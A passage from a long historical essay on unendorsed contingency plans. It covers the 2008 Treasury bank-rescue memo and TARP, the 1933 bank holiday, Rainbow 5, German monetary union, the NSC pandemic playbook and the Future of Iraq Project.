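Swagel and Kashkari worked from outside estimates that US financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. They imagined a $500 billion government fund that would roughly offset those losses through a mix of asset purchases, capital injections and new private investment. Paulson preferred asset purchases. Jester and colleagues explain that he disliked anything resembling nationalisation and feared that government-owned banks would struggle to return to profit and private ownership.

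The memo was also thin. In an interview that McCormick quotes, Kashkari later recalled that it had ten pages and six or eight ideas, with "No details, just concepts". It was closer to a list of options than to a full contingency plan. The Treasury had no auction system for buying the assets and no standard contract for investing in a bank.

### Why the Treasury could not ask in April

Swagel attributes the delay mainly to politics. In April 2008 the economy was still growing, and the government had only just begun sending out tax rebates to support it. The Democratic Congress and Bush's White House distrusted each other. Swagel writes that it was "unimaginable" that Congress would give the secretary such a fund, and "doubly unimaginable" that it would do so without expecting him to spend the money at once. Paulson and Bernanke could get the fund only by announcing that the financial system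 was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

Asking Congress could also have caused the collapse. If the secretary had said that the banks might need $500 billion and Congress had refused, every lender would have learned of both the need and the refusal on the same day. Michele Davis, who ran the Treasury's public communications, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in the Miller Center interview. Officials could not get the powers without causing alarm, and the alarm would do damage before they had them. European officials faced a similar difficulty with Greek savers four years later, though they could at least draft Plan Z without asking a parliament for money.

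This account comes from people with an interest in showing that they could not have acted sooner, and Swagel concedes that readers will find his paper defensive. But it has some support. After Bear Stearns fell, Paulson and Bernanke asked Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House committee on financial services, about getting the powers they needed. Paulson recalls Frank saying that they could get them only by telling Congress to expect a catastrophe and the failure of Lehman Brothers, another investment bank. Saying that in public would have brought Lehman down.

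Events in July give mixed support. Investors were losing confidence in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies they had assumed the government would back. On 13 July Paulson asked Congress for almost unlimited power to lend to the companies and buy their securities, hoping that he would not have to use it. Congress passed the law by 30 July, so it could act fast when it could see the trouble. But the companies' shares kept falling, and by 7 September the government had taken control of both. That tends to confirm Swagel's suspicion that a rescue fund could not have sat unused for long.

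The political argument explains why the Treasury did not ask for a vote in the spring, but not why the proposal it eventually sent to Congress was only three pages long. Officials can draft a bill in private months before anyone introduces it.

### The $700 billion request

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Fed rescued AIG, a giant insurer. Losses on Lehman's debt pushed shares in the Reserve Fund, a large money market fund, below the $1 that investors had treated as guaranteed. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds between 5 and 19 September, and companies that depended on these funds for short-term loans began telling the Treasury they might not be able to pay their staff.

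On 17 September Paulson told his staff that the response had to be simple enough for markets to understand, large enough to be overwhelming, and explicitly approved by Congress. Staff spent much of that night on calls with the Fed, and Swagel writes that the broad options they arrived at were "familiar from the 'break the glass' work". This is the best evidence that the Treasury adopted the memo's plan rather than just producing a similar one, since Paulson's advisers included the people who had written the memo. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil*, the Treasury also gave dissatisfaction with the earlier, improvised rescues of individual firms as a reason for the broader plan.

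Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders on the evening of 18 September and asked for authority to buy troubled assets. The written proposal of 20 September requested $700 billion, up from $500 billion in the memo, and gave the secretary wide discretion. A clause barring courts from reviewing his decisions caused an outcry. Swagel says the Treasury meant the text as a starting point, but he accepts that sending something so sparse was a mistake.

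Negotiators from both parties agreed on a longer bill on 27 September. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected it by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 per cent that day, wiping out more than $1 trillion. Calomiris and Khan (2015) observe in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* that the fall in share prices weakened some of the resistance. An amended bill passed the House on 3 October by 263 to 171, and Bush signed it the same day. The fund became the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. Congress released only the first $350 billion and required a further vote for the rest. It also limited executives' pay at participating firms and created so many layers of oversight that Treasury staff joked that their overseers outnumbered them.

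The law depended on political support that no version of the memo could have secured, and the politics could easily have gone differently. A presidential election was five weeks away, and both candidates were running against Bush's record. In the Miller Center interview, Paulson says he would not have got the law if either Barack Obama or John McCain had opposed it, and he was anxious about McCain for weeks. His colleagues also credit the working relations they had built with Democratic leaders over the tax rebates in January.

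A leader who has to declare an emergency to open a policy window may make the emergency worse. Paulson and Bernanke had to frighten Congress to get the law passed, and the public heard their warnings too. Swagel thinks these warnings, followed by the sight of Congress voting the plan down, must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending that autumn, though he leaves the size of the effect to later research.

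### From buying assets to buying shares

The law's passage did not calm financial markets. The Dow Jones share index fell 18 per cent in the following week, and several European governments had to nationalise failing institutions. The gap between the rate banks charge each other for a one-month loan and a nearly riskless rate, a common measure of distrust among banks, rose from about 2.5 percentage points to almost 3.5.

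By then the Treasury was already changing its plan. Swagel says Paulson switched to capital injections because markets kept deteriorating after the law passed, and insists that the request to buy assets had been sincere. Jester and colleagues place the change earlier. They say that while the Treasury was negotiating the second version of the bill, they and Bernanke told Paulson that solving the crisis would probably require capital injections, and Paulson agreed and told Bush so. Both accounts are compatible with a sincere request on 20 September. But if Jester and his colleagues have the order right, Paulson already expected to need capital injections when the House voted on 3 October for the plan to buy assets.

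The wording of the law allowed the change. It defined troubled assets as mortgages and related securities, plus any other financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, judged it necessary to buy for financial stability. Calomiris and Khan think Congress authorised share purchases "almost as an afterthought", and find the power hard to spot in the statute. Jester and colleagues say the breadth was deliberate, because they had doubted that asset purchases would be enough and wanted broad authority. The two accounts may describe the same clause from outside and inside the department. Either way, if the law had covered only Paulson's preferred option, he would have had to go back to Congress in the worst week of the crisis.

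Treasury staff had for some time been working on a version of the new programme that would match private investment in a bank, but by October even strong banks could hardly find private investors. Between 9 and 13 October, staff and outside lawyers wrote the terms for an investment by the government alone. The Treasury would buy non-voting preferred shares worth between 1 and 3 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. The shares would pay 5 per cent a year for five years and 9 per cent after that, to encourage banks to buy them back. The Treasury would also receive warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price, so that taxpayers would gain if the bank recovered.

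The government had no legal power to make a healthy bank take the money, so it set terms that a sensible bank would want to accept. On 13 October Paulson put them to the heads of nine large banks, all of whom accepted. Swagel says that most needed little persuading, but Calomiris and Khan write that Paulson effectively forced the largest ones to join. Distrust among banks then fell sharply. The gap in lending rates dropped to about 1 percentage point, which was still twice its level before Lehman failed. The share purchases do not explain all of the fall, because on the same day the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, began guaranteeing banks' new debt. Swagel cites an estimate that most of the benefit to investors came from those guarantees, which were not among the memo's four options.

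For a few more weeks, the Treasury kept preparing to buy assets. Paulson decided on 26 October to cancel the auctions and announced the decision on 12 November. By then, the four options had turned out very differently.

| Option in the memo | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Buy troubled assets | Paulson chose it in September and dropped it in October without a single auction |
| Insure troubled assets | The government guaranteed a $306 billion pool of Citigroup's assets in November |
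| Buy stakes in banks | The Treasury set aside $250 billion and had invested about $205 billion in 707 institutions by the end of 2009 |
| Refinance risky mortgages | Officials considered it again in September but kept the money for the banks |

Treasury staff had drafted another plan in October 2007, to subsidise mortgage interest payments for people at risk of losing their homes. Congress was unwilling to help borrowers whom voters considered irresponsible, so the plan was not adopted under Bush. The Obama administration introduced a refined version in March 2009.

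### Was the first choice wrong?

Many economists thought from the start that the Treasury should have bought shares in banks rather than distressed assets. Baily and Litan (2008), writing while the Treasury was reportedly still considering the change, argued that adding capital directly might do more to give banks confidence in each other. Paulson came to agree. He recalled in the Miller Center interview that he answered "we made a mistake" when Bush asked how he would explain the reversal to the public.

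The economic argument was about the price the government would pay. When the government buys an asset from a bank, the bank's capital changes by the price minus the value at which the bank carried the asset in its accounts. In an invented example, a security would sell for $60 before the rescue and $66 once the government announces it will be buying. If the bank has already written the security down to $60, selling at $66 adds $6 of capital. If the bank still carries it at $80, the same sale removes $14 of capital. Critics therefore concluded that asset purchases could help only if the Treasury deliberately overpaid. Swagel replied publicly at the time that overpaying was unnecessary, because the announcement itself would raise prices and the bank would be better off than before the programme existed. His reply works for the bank that has written the security down. For the other bank, an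 auction could expose losses that investors had not yet counted, which is one of the reasons Jester and colleagues give for preferring shares. Swagel thought the Treasury could have managed this risk by adjusting how much of each security it bought.

The practical argument against buying assets is harder to answer. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, each with its own pool of loans. The first real auction might have taken place in December and bought a few hundred million dollars' worth. Swagel expected later auctions to reach $5 billion to $10 billion a month, and thought the programme needed at least $200 billion to make a difference, which would have taken twenty months even at the higher rate. Buying shares also made the money go further. Jester and his colleagues estimated that a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, whereas a dollar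 spent on assets bought a dollar of assets.

Swagel defends the first choice mainly by arguing that Congress would never have voted for share purchases. He says House Republicans would not have voted for a bill that opponents could call nationalisation, and Democrats would not have passed something so unpopular without Republican votes. This is plausible, since the House rejected even the milder version and the shift to share purchases provoked what the government's auditors called a "backlash" in Congress. But nobody tested the claim. Calomiris and Khan point out that the hearings dealt narrowly with Paulson's proposal and that Congress invited no independent witness with a different one, although Senator Charles Schumer had in mid-September publicly suggested buying preferred shares, citing the precedent of 1933. Paulson also objected to government ownership of banks on principle, so political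 calculation can't fully explain his first choice.

Even if this defence is right, members of Congress were bound to feel misled when the Treasury abandoned the only plan they would accept. By early November, officials doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money.

### What would have happened without the memo

Most of the memo's ideas would have reached Paulson anyway. Bankers and investors had been urging the Treasury to buy troubled assets for months, and the memo grew out of that advice. By October, economists, a senator and several European governments were recommending or making capital injections. The Treasury could also improvise. It had no prepared plan to guarantee money market funds, but on 19 September, three days after the Reserve Fund's trouble became public, it announced a guarantee using an emergency fund it already controlled. Banks complained at once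 that the guarantee put them at a disadvantage, a side effect the Treasury might have caught if it had spent a few weeks drafting the plan.

Without the memo, Paulson would probably still have gone to Congress in September and asked to buy assets. He might have gone some days later, while his staff and the Fed's were still disagreeing about the basic choices. That delay could have been expensive, though its cost is impossible to estimate. The memo also had influence through Kashkari, who helped write it and went on to run the office that spent the money. It had less influence on the final programme, and the Treasury still had to write the terms of the share purchases in four days.

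Friedman's remark fits this history, but it would have fitted almost equally well if the Treasury had bought the assets or insured them, since all of these ideas were lying around. Kingdon's account fits the timing better, because specialists had worked over the options before the window opened, and the proposal passed within about two weeks of Paulson's meeting with congressional leaders. The garbage can model seems to fit the fund's later history better than its origin, when officials used the memo for exactly the kind of crisis they had written it for. Once Congress had created a large fund and loosely defined what it could buy, the car industry's troubles arrived, and the Treasury used the fund for those too.

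Allison's model is the most useful for explaining the reversal. The Treasury had never run an auction for complicated mortgage securities. After weeks of work, with expert help from universities, its outside contractor's staff still did not seem to understand why the form of the auction mattered. Buying preferred shares on standard terms was much closer to ordinary financial practice, and bank regulators who already knew the applicants could help process their applications. Calomiris and Khan suggest that governments design a bank assistance programme in advance, so that they can settle its terms with more thought and less politics. In 2008 that would have meant testing an auction and agreeing a share contract with the regulators over the summer. The Treasury could have done much of that work without asking Congress for anything.

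## Three unendorsed plans that leaders later used

Leaders have also used plans that had less support than the 2008 bank-rescue memo, whose drafters at least had a sympathetic Treasury secretary. In March 1933 the new US president, Franklin Roosevelt, closed the country's banks with a proclamation that officials had drafted for Herbert Hoover, his predecessor. In December 1941 the United States went to war with a plan that Roosevelt had not approved. In February 1990 the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, offered East Germany the Deutsche Mark, eight days after a mid-level official submitted a paper on how to do it.

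### The American bank holiday of 1933

A bank holiday is an order closing the banks, so depositors can't withdraw their money. Officials at the US Treasury and the Fed had considered a legal power for something similar long before they needed it. According to the Cato Institute, President Herbert Hoover's advisers first thought in January 1932 of restricting the Fed's gold payments under a wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, but nothing came of the idea. After Michigan closed its banks in mid-February 1933 and panic spread to other states, Walter Wyatt, the Fed board's general counsel, drafted a resolution that used the law.

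Hoover had lost the November election to Franklin Roosevelt but would stay in office until 4 March. Officials had also tried to interest Roosevelt. Awalt, then acting head of the office that supervised national banks, recalls in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969) that he asked a Democratic senator to warn Roosevelt about the banks' condition. The senator did so, but Awalt "got no comfort" from the senator's report.

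Hoover's attitude is less clear. Jabaily writes in *Bank Holiday of 1933* that he was refusing to meet his Treasury secretary, Ogden Mills, and the head of the Federal Reserve Board, Eugene Meyer. But the board's minutes (Federal Reserve Board, 1933) show that on 2 March he wrote to ask for its advice and for the text of a proclamation, which he thought he should issue before the banks opened the next morning. He had in mind a limit on the use of coin and currency. The board went further and unanimously favoured closing the banks on Friday, Saturday and Monday, with Congress passing a law by Tuesday.

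The attorney general, William Mitchell, helped draft the proclamation that evening. He thought the 1917 law gave the president "sufficient color of authority", meaning a plausible legal basis, but he would not advise Hoover to use it unless the incoming administration agreed. Dighe reports in *Saving Private Capitalism* that Hoover also wanted Roosevelt's public endorsement, but Roosevelt was willing only to refrain from opposing him. Late that night the board learned that Hoover would not act, and adjourned.

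The legal doubt explains much of this. Mitchell feared that a court would strike down a bank holiday unless Congress approved it afterwards, and the Democrats controlled Congress. Hoover could not count on their votes without Roosevelt's help, but Roosevelt could expect them as soon as he took office, so using the same draft was much safer for Roosevelt than for Hoover.

The New York Fed's gold reserve had fallen below the legal minimum on 1 March, and by late on 3 March Roosevelt had told a senior senator that he would close the banks. Treasury officials kept telephoning governors through the night and secured bank holidays in New York and Illinois. Dighe counts all 48 states as having closed or restricted their banks by the morning of the inauguration, while Jabaily counts 37.

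Roosevelt issued his proclamation at one in the morning on 6 March, thirty-six hours after taking the oath. Jabaily says its text came from the drafts prepared for Hoover. Several of Hoover's officials stayed on and did most of the work on the emergency banking bill that followed. Wyatt later said that the new administration "apparently had no plans about the banking system, none whatever". He had an interest in saying so, but Raymond Moley, the Roosevelt adviser who sat in on the drafting, admitted that he knew little about banking. Awalt's editors add that two of the bill's main parts predated the new administration. One let the government appoint conservators to run weak banks, and the other let it buy shares in banks that needed capital.

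The drafts contained little on how to end the holiday. In less than a week, Treasury and Fed officials had to sort thousands of banks into those that were sound, those that might recover and those that would never reopen. They also printed $10 million of scrip, a substitute for cash, before the new Treasury secretary, William Woodin, decided that the public would not trust it and chose to issue extra banknotes instead. On 9 March, Congress took nine hours to pass the Emergency Banking Act, which declared the holiday legal after the fact. By 15 March, banks with 90 per cent of the country's banking resources were open and taking in more money than they paid out, though about 4,000 banks never reopened.

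Economists disagree about which measure ended the panic. Dighe gives much of the credit to the review of the banks. He cites William Silber, who credits the new banknotes because they worked almost like deposit insurance, and Barrie Wigmore, who credits the return of gold to the banks. If Dighe or Silber is right, the officials' drafts mainly gave those officials a week to settle the measures that mattered more.

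### Plan Dog and Rainbow 5

Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, wrote a strategy memorandum on 12 November 1940, a week after Roosevelt won a third term. It set out four options, lettered A to D, and Stark recommended D, or "Dog" in the navy's spelling alphabet. Under Plan Dog, the United States would fight alongside Britain against Germany in the Atlantic and stay on the defensive against Japan. Stark reasoned in the Navy Department's *Plan Dog Memo* (1940) that "if Britain wins decisively against Germany we could win everywhere", but that if Britain lost, the United States might not win anywhere.

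Stark opened the memo by saying he wanted "some light" on the major decisions the president might make. He had to prepare the navy for war without knowing which war it would be, and a written proposal was one way to get an answer from Roosevelt.

Roosevelt had given Stark little public guidance. During the campaign he had promised not to send Americans to fight in a foreign war, but he was already taking sides, having let Britain have army weapons in June 1940 and fifty old destroyers in September. According to a paper in the proceedings *XVIII Congresso Internazionale di Storia Militare* (1992), Roosevelt decided to accept Plan Dog soon after the election. He acted on it more cautiously. Rauchway (2024) recounts in *Betty expects* that on 2 December he invited the British to Washington for talks between the two countries' military staffs. These talks committed him to very little. Stark was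 less cautious, and four days before the invitation he had ordered twenty sets of Royal Navy signal flags so that American ships could communicate with British ones.

The planners turned the results of the staff talks into a full war plan, Rainbow 5, which put the defeat of Germany first. The secretaries of war and the navy approved it on 2 June 1941. Roosevelt neither approved nor disapproved it. He had approved Rainbow 4, a plan for defending the western hemisphere, the previous year, but signing Rainbow 5 would have put his name to a European war that Congress had not declared. In January 1941, he had given Stark oral permission for the navy's related plans to escort ships across the Atlantic.

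Roosevelt was right to be cautious about putting plans on paper. Days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, two newspapers revealed a secret plan for an army of ten million men, half of whom would invade Europe. American Heritage identifies the document as Rainbow 5 and says Roosevelt had ordered the planning, which made the story look like proof that he had deceived voters. Even if he did order it, he had not committed himself to using the plan.

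Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and Germany declared war four days later, which removed the political objection to the plan. Its central choice, to put Germany first, then guided American strategy. On 21 December, thirteen months after Stark's memo, the Joint Board of senior army and navy officers approved two papers on general strategy for a conference with the British, according to the U.S. State Department's *Pre-Conference Papers*. But the planners could not choose how the war began. The United States entered it with a damaged Pacific fleet and had to fight Japan at once, in the ocean where Stark had hoped to do as little as possible.

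### The West German papers on monetary union

The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, and large numbers of East Germans began moving west, where they had full rights as citizens. Thilo Sarrazin ran the West German finance ministry's section on national currency questions, which had four staff. Sarrazin (2011), in *Die Vorbereitung der deutsch-deutschen Währungsunion 1989/90*, recalls that nobody in the ministry of 1,800 people was responsible for the East German economy, so he became the ministry's expert on it within days by attending every meeting.

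Most proposals at the time would have reformed the East German economy in stages. Sarrazin came to think these could not work while the border was open. An East German family could register for West German welfare, worth up to 1,000 Deutschmarks a month, and exchange the money for about 7,000 East German marks. An ordinary job in the East paid between 1,100 and 1,500. Once enough people noticed, few would have a reason to keep working there. The government could either put back some sort of barrier or bring in the Deutschmark quickly.

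Zank (2019), in *Insufficient data, short time spans, illusions and multiple pressures*, reconstructs the decision from the chancellery's files and participants' accounts. Wolfgang Schäuble, then the interior minister, had already proposed a monetary union to Chancellor Helmut Kohl and his advisers in mid-December, and most of those present thought it too early. Sarrazin's first paper on the subject followed on 21 December. Horst Köhler, who soon became the ministry's state secretary, favoured secrecy and did not want the ideas written down, so Sarrazin discussed them with only two superiors. He also avoided asking the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, for any figures, because he expected it to oppose him.

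In January, the ministry was still working on a ten-point plan in which monetary union would come last, after years of reform. On Friday 26 January, Köhler told Sarrazin to write up the faster version, and on Monday morning Sarrazin delivered fourteen pages. He proposed that East Germany get the Deutschmark and in return adopt a market economy on the same day, 1 January 1991.

He had to show that this would not cause inflation in the West. His method was to estimate how much East Germany would add to West Germany's capacity to produce, since the supply of money could safely grow by the same proportion. East Germany had 8.6 million workers to West Germany's 29.7 million, and he assumed that they were 40 per cent as productive:

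(8.6 / 29.7) × 0.4 = 0.116, or 11.6 per cent

East Germans' incomes, counted in their own marks, came to 12.1 per cent of West Germans'. The two figures were so close that he thought incomes could be converted at one Deutschmark to one East German mark. But Zank puts actual productivity at about a sixth of the West German level, which reduces the result of the same sum to only 4.8 per cent. The calculation also tested only for inflation, not whether an East German factory that paid its workers in Deutschmarks could sell anything.

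Sarrazin says Kohl had accepted the idea by the next evening, though Zank says the news reached the ministry a few days later. People were still leaving East Germany, its first free election was due on 18 March, and a rival in Kohl's own party was about to publicly demand a monetary union, but no single crisis forced the decision. Kohl made his offer on 6 February, a day before the rival's speech. The Bundesbank's president, Karl Otto Pöhl, was in East Berlin that day telling reporters the idea was premature. Sarrazin says the finance minister, Theo Waigel, had tried to warn Pöhl gently by quoting a television series, but Pöhl apparently did not watch it.

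East Germany adopted the Deutschmark on 1 July 1990, less than five months after the offer and six months earlier than Sarrazin had planned. Most of his outline survived, including the single changeover date and the 1:1 rate for wages. But the treaty converted most savings at two East German marks to one Deutschmark, with a better rate for an initial amount that depended on the saver's age. It also halved the debts of East German companies, which Sarrazin had wanted to cancel.

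### Who chose the exchange rate

East German industry collapsed after the changeover. Zank reports that industrial production in the first half of 1991 was a third of its level a year earlier, and that 2.5 million of the 8.9 million jobs in 1989 had disappeared by 1996. West Germany transferred 131 billion Deutschmarks to the East in 1991 alone.

Some economists had objected to any quick union. On 9 February the chairman of the government's council of economic experts, Hans Schneider, wrote to Kohl that economic reform should come first. He warned that wages would otherwise rise ahead of productivity, East German companies would not survive foreign competition, and the West would have to pay for the consequences. Zank calls the letter prophetic but doubts that anyone could have carried out such reforms while the East German state was dissolving. Hoffmann (2000), in *Die Währungsunion*, disagrees.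 He thinks a binding treaty could have set a later date for unification, as one did for Hong Kong, and that West Germany could have coped with the migrants in the meantime.

A narrower objection concerned the rate for wages. On 30 March the Bundesbank recommended 2:1, because 1:1 would leave most East German companies with costs they could not survive. East Germans protested when the proposal became public. Many West German politicians had talked of 1:1 during the election campaign, and the new East German government included it in the programme it presented to the Volkskammer (1990), East Germany's parliament. By late April, senior officials in Bonn considered 2:1 for wages politically unrealistic. Kohl's coalition leaders settled on 1:1 on 1 May. They even rejected a proposal to use wages from January, before a round of generous pay rises.

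Politicians ignored good advice from the Bundesbank, but the finance ministry's paper had recommended 1:1 for wages. Sarrazin still defended the rate in 2011, arguing that 2:1 would have halved living standards overnight because the government was also ending subsidies on most prices. He had also been open about the risks, predicting in his paper that 1.4 million people would be unemployed. The coalition's leaders chose the rate for electoral reasons, but they could have found support for it in the ministry's work.

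A 2:1 rate might not have saved many companies. Hoffmann cites a calculation that East German exports to West Germany in 1989 earned, in Deutschmarks, only 23 per cent of what they had cost to make in East German marks. An exporter would have needed a rate of about 4.4:1 to break even, or 2.8:1 on another estimate he gives. At 2:1 the average exporter would still have lost money, even if all its costs had halved. Hoffmann also argues that trade unions would have pushed wages towards the western level whatever the starting rate, and he dismisses the quarrel over wages as a fuss about nothing. That seems too strong, because a lower starting point would have given the better companies more time. But his figures suggest that the speed of the currency union did more damage than the rate.

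The ministry's paper probably handled company debts better than the treaty did. Planners in East Berlin had assigned these debts to companies more or less arbitrarily, and after the changeover the companies had to pay more than twice the old interest rate on what remained. Waigel had resisted cancelling the debts in full because of the cost to the federal budget, but the government cancelled almost all of them a couple of years later.

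### Whether the plans changed the decisions

| | Bank holiday, 1933 | Rainbow 5, 1941 | Monetary union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the scale of endorsement | Ordered, then refused, by Hoover; no commitment from Roosevelt | Approved by two secretaries; tolerated by Roosevelt | Tolerated in the ministry until 26 January, then ordered |
| Time to adoption | 36 hours after Roosevelt took office | About two weeks after Pearl Harbor | Eight days from the paper to Kohl's offer |
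| Main alteration | Officials added a review of the banks | Heavy fighting in the Pacific from the start | Earlier date; company debts halved, not cancelled |
| Probable effect | Faster decision | Firmer decision | Faster decision, with fewer alternatives considered |

Nobody had forbidden any of the three plans, and in each case someone senior knew of the work and protected it. Mills was at the Treasury conferences, Stark ran the navy, and Köhler took the Deutschmark paper to his minister himself. These cases are therefore not evidence about the two analysts who keep a draft in a drawer.

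The bank holiday is the clearest example of a plan that only saved time. By 4 March most states had closed or restricted their banks, and Roosevelt had made up his mind the night before. Without the plan, he could still have had a short proclamation written in a day or two, if someone had thought of the 1917 law. But gold was leaving the banks by the hour, so saving even a day or two was useful.

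Rainbow 5 may have had more influence on the decision itself. Japan had attacked, and a president with no plan would have been under strong pressure to send everything to the Pacific. But American and British officers had already agreed to put Germany first, and abandoning that agreement would have meant planning again with an ally in the middle of a war. Roosevelt might still have put Germany first without any plan, since he had favoured Britain well before Stark wrote to him.

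Sarrazin makes the boldest claim for his own work. He argues that no minister starts anything large without a paper from his officials explaining how to do it, and that nobody else in the ministry, the Bundesbank or the research institutes would have written this one. The record only partly supports him. Schäuble had raised the idea in December, an opposition politician had published an article proposing it on 19 January, and the chancellery was preparing papers of its own. Kohl would very likely have made some offer before the March election. But Busch confirms that Kohl already had an outline treaty from the finance ministry to draw on when he made his offer, which must have helped him act quickly and be specific. The speed also affected the substance. Hoffmann complains that economists had barely begun to compare fixed and floating exchange rates when Kohl's announcement made the question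 moot.

### The plans nobody used

These three plans are well known because leaders used them, so they are a poor guide to how often leaders use unendorsed plans. Suppose that officials in several countries wrote two hundred such plans over a century and leaders adopted three (invented figures). The adoption rate would be 1.5 per cent, but a historian who studied only the three famous cases would find that leaders had adopted every plan. If officials had written only ten, the rate would be 30 per cent, and the historian would see the same three cases.

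The same problem affects any lesson about how to draft such plans. Sarrazin worked in secret with two colleagues and did not consult the experts who were likely to object. His plan was adopted, but perhaps most failed plans began that way too. Learning whether secrecy helps would require comparing the plans that leaders used with similar ones that they did not.

West Germany in 1990 allows a small comparison of this kind, because many of the losing proposals were public. The chambers of commerce had a three-stage plan, and the industry federation had a five-stage plan leading to monetary union at the end of 1992. The economics minister proposed his own three-stage plan on the day of Kohl's offer, and the finance ministry had its ten-point plan. Kohl's announcement ended all four. This list still leaves out any proposals that nobody published or kept.

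Memoirs make the bias worse, because an official whose plan was discarded has much less reason to write one than Sarrazin, who subtitled his article "My contribution to German unity". A fair count would have to start from every plan that one department drafted in, say, ten years and trace what became of each. That would need a register of drafts, which officials avoid creating when they plan without permission, and the officials who wrote Plan Z would not even email each other.

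## Plans that were ignored or did not fit the crisis

Some unused plans leave records, usually because a crisis went badly and journalists or a public inquiry investigated what had been prepared. These cases are no more representative than the famous successes, since nobody holds an inquiry into an unused plan for a crisis that never came. But they show in detail how plans fail. Decision-makers may not know about the plan, or may know about it and prefer something else. They may follow it and find that it doesn't suit the crisis. Or they may lack the staff, equipment or legal powers to carry it out. Each failure needs a different remedy. Briefing a new minister, for example, makes them aware of the plan but doesn't supply missing equipment.

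### The American pandemic playbook

In 2016, staff at the US National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, finished a 69-page guide to handling disease outbreaks. They drew on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, for which the government had no suitable plan. Amy Pope, a White House official at the time, said the government had a playbook for influenza but that Ebola did not fit it, according to meeting notes published by the One Health Commission. *Federal Pandemic Response Plans* (Meyer, 2022), a background paper for a pandemic exercise, also found that the vast majority of federal plans dealt only with influenza.

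The new guide was the National Security Council's *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016). It consists largely of questions for officials to ask, the agencies that could answer them, and the decisions that might have to go to senior officials. Under its triggers, one human case of a dangerous new disease anywhere in the world would count as an "elevated threat", and several confirmed cases of a pathogen with pandemic potential would count as a "credible threat". It lists SARS and other novel coronaviruses among the diseases of most concern, so Covid-19 was the kind of event it was written for. By these triggers, the United States would have faced a credible threat in January 2020.

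Donald Trump's administration was briefed on the playbook in 2017, and Tom Bossert, his homeland security adviser, was enthusiastic about it, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*, which summarises reporting by Politico. But Bossert's enthusiasm did not commit the administration to using the playbook, and in 2018 John Bolton, the new national security adviser, forced him out and disbanded the NSC directorate that kept it. Politico's main charge, quoted in beSpacific's *Trump team failed to follow NSC’s pandemic playbook*, was that by early 2020 the administration was behind the playbook's timeline for detecting outbreaks, securing extra money and considering the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry to make essential goods.

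The administration replied that it had replaced the playbook. An NSC official told Politico that the document was dated and that later biodefence policies had superseded it. In May 2020 the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, said that two fuller documents had taken its place. The claim had some basis, since the health department had a pandemic crisis action plan from 2018, and on 13 March 2020 the government issued a Covid-19 response plan adapted from it. But the department had written its plan for influenza. The playbook was also meant to complement an earlier version of that plan, so a newer version was a weak reason to shelve the playbook.

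The published accounts describe a reorganisation, whereas "discarded" and "replaced" both suggest that somebody compared the playbook with an alternative and chose between them. Some officials may have rejected the playbook in 2018, while others who needed it in 2020 had never heard of it.

Following the list of questions might not have helped very much. It was not intended as a comprehensive concept of operations. The Independent picked out one question, about whether health workers had enough protective equipment. Many did not in the spring of 2020, and asking the question would not have increased the supply. At best, somebody would have asked it in January rather than March and placed orders before other governments did.

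### The Future of Iraq Project

Rivalry between departments can also keep a plan from the people who need it. The US State Department began planning for Iraq after Saddam Hussein in October 2001, about seventeen months before the American invasion. *New State Department Releases on the "Future of Iraq" Project* (Hassen, 2006) describes the work from released documents. Thomas Warrick, a State Department official, organised more than 200 Iraqi lawyers, engineers, doctors and other experts into 17 working groups. The exiles among them ranged from monarchists to communists, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). The groups met 33 times between July 2002 and April 2003 and produced 1,200 pages in 13 volumes.

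Some of their warnings were good. The group on justice wrote that criminals might kill and loot immediately after the regime fell. The group on democracy warned that former members of the ruling Ba'ath Party, particularly soldiers, could become a destabilising force if they had no work. Another group thought that restoring electricity quickly would strongly affect how Iraqis felt about the occupying forces. Soon after arriving in May 2003, Paul Bremer, the American administrator, removed former party members from positions of authority and disbanded the army.

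By then the State Department had lost control of postwar planning, which a presidential directive of 20 January 2003 had given to the Defense Department. Jay Garner, the retired general who ran the new planning office, says that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told him to ignore the project. Garner also asked for Warrick to join his staff, but his superiors refused. Judith Yaphe, a former CIA analyst, told The Foreign Service Journal that the Pentagon had "blacklisted" Warrick because he did not support its vision, which she identified with the exile leader Ahmad Chalabi. The journal was hardly neutral, since it belongs to the diplomats' professional association.

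Douglas Feith, who ran policy at the Pentagon, denies most of this. In War and Decision's *Misconception 5*, an extract from his memoir, he says he encouraged his staff to take part in the project and thought some of its work valuable. But he insists that it produced concept papers, not a plan, and that some of the papers set out competing views without choosing between them. He also says that Iraqi exiles wrote the papers and that no State Department official ever presented them to the NSC as the department's own proposal. Feith adds that the main opposition to the project's key recommendations came from the State Department's leaders, Colin Powell and Richard Armitage.

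He is right that it was not a contingency plan. Hassen, who admires the project, reports that the final study had six pages on education and more than 200 on transitional justice, and that the group on refugees never met. The advice could also support opposite decisions. The democracy group wanted to remove Ba'athist influence from "all facets of Iraqi life", which an official could have quoted to justify a purge, but it did not want to abolish the existing administration, which kept some order.

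But Feith's defence doesn't explain the refusal to let Warrick work for Garner. Garner had about eight weeks between the directive and the invasion, so even concept papers would have been a useful start, particularly with the man who had organised them. The Pentagon had little to use instead. Rumsfeld later said that the government had relied on "quickly assembled ad hoc efforts", according to testimony by SIGIR, the inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction. Prewar planners had imagined a $2.4 billion programme, but it grew to $60 billion.

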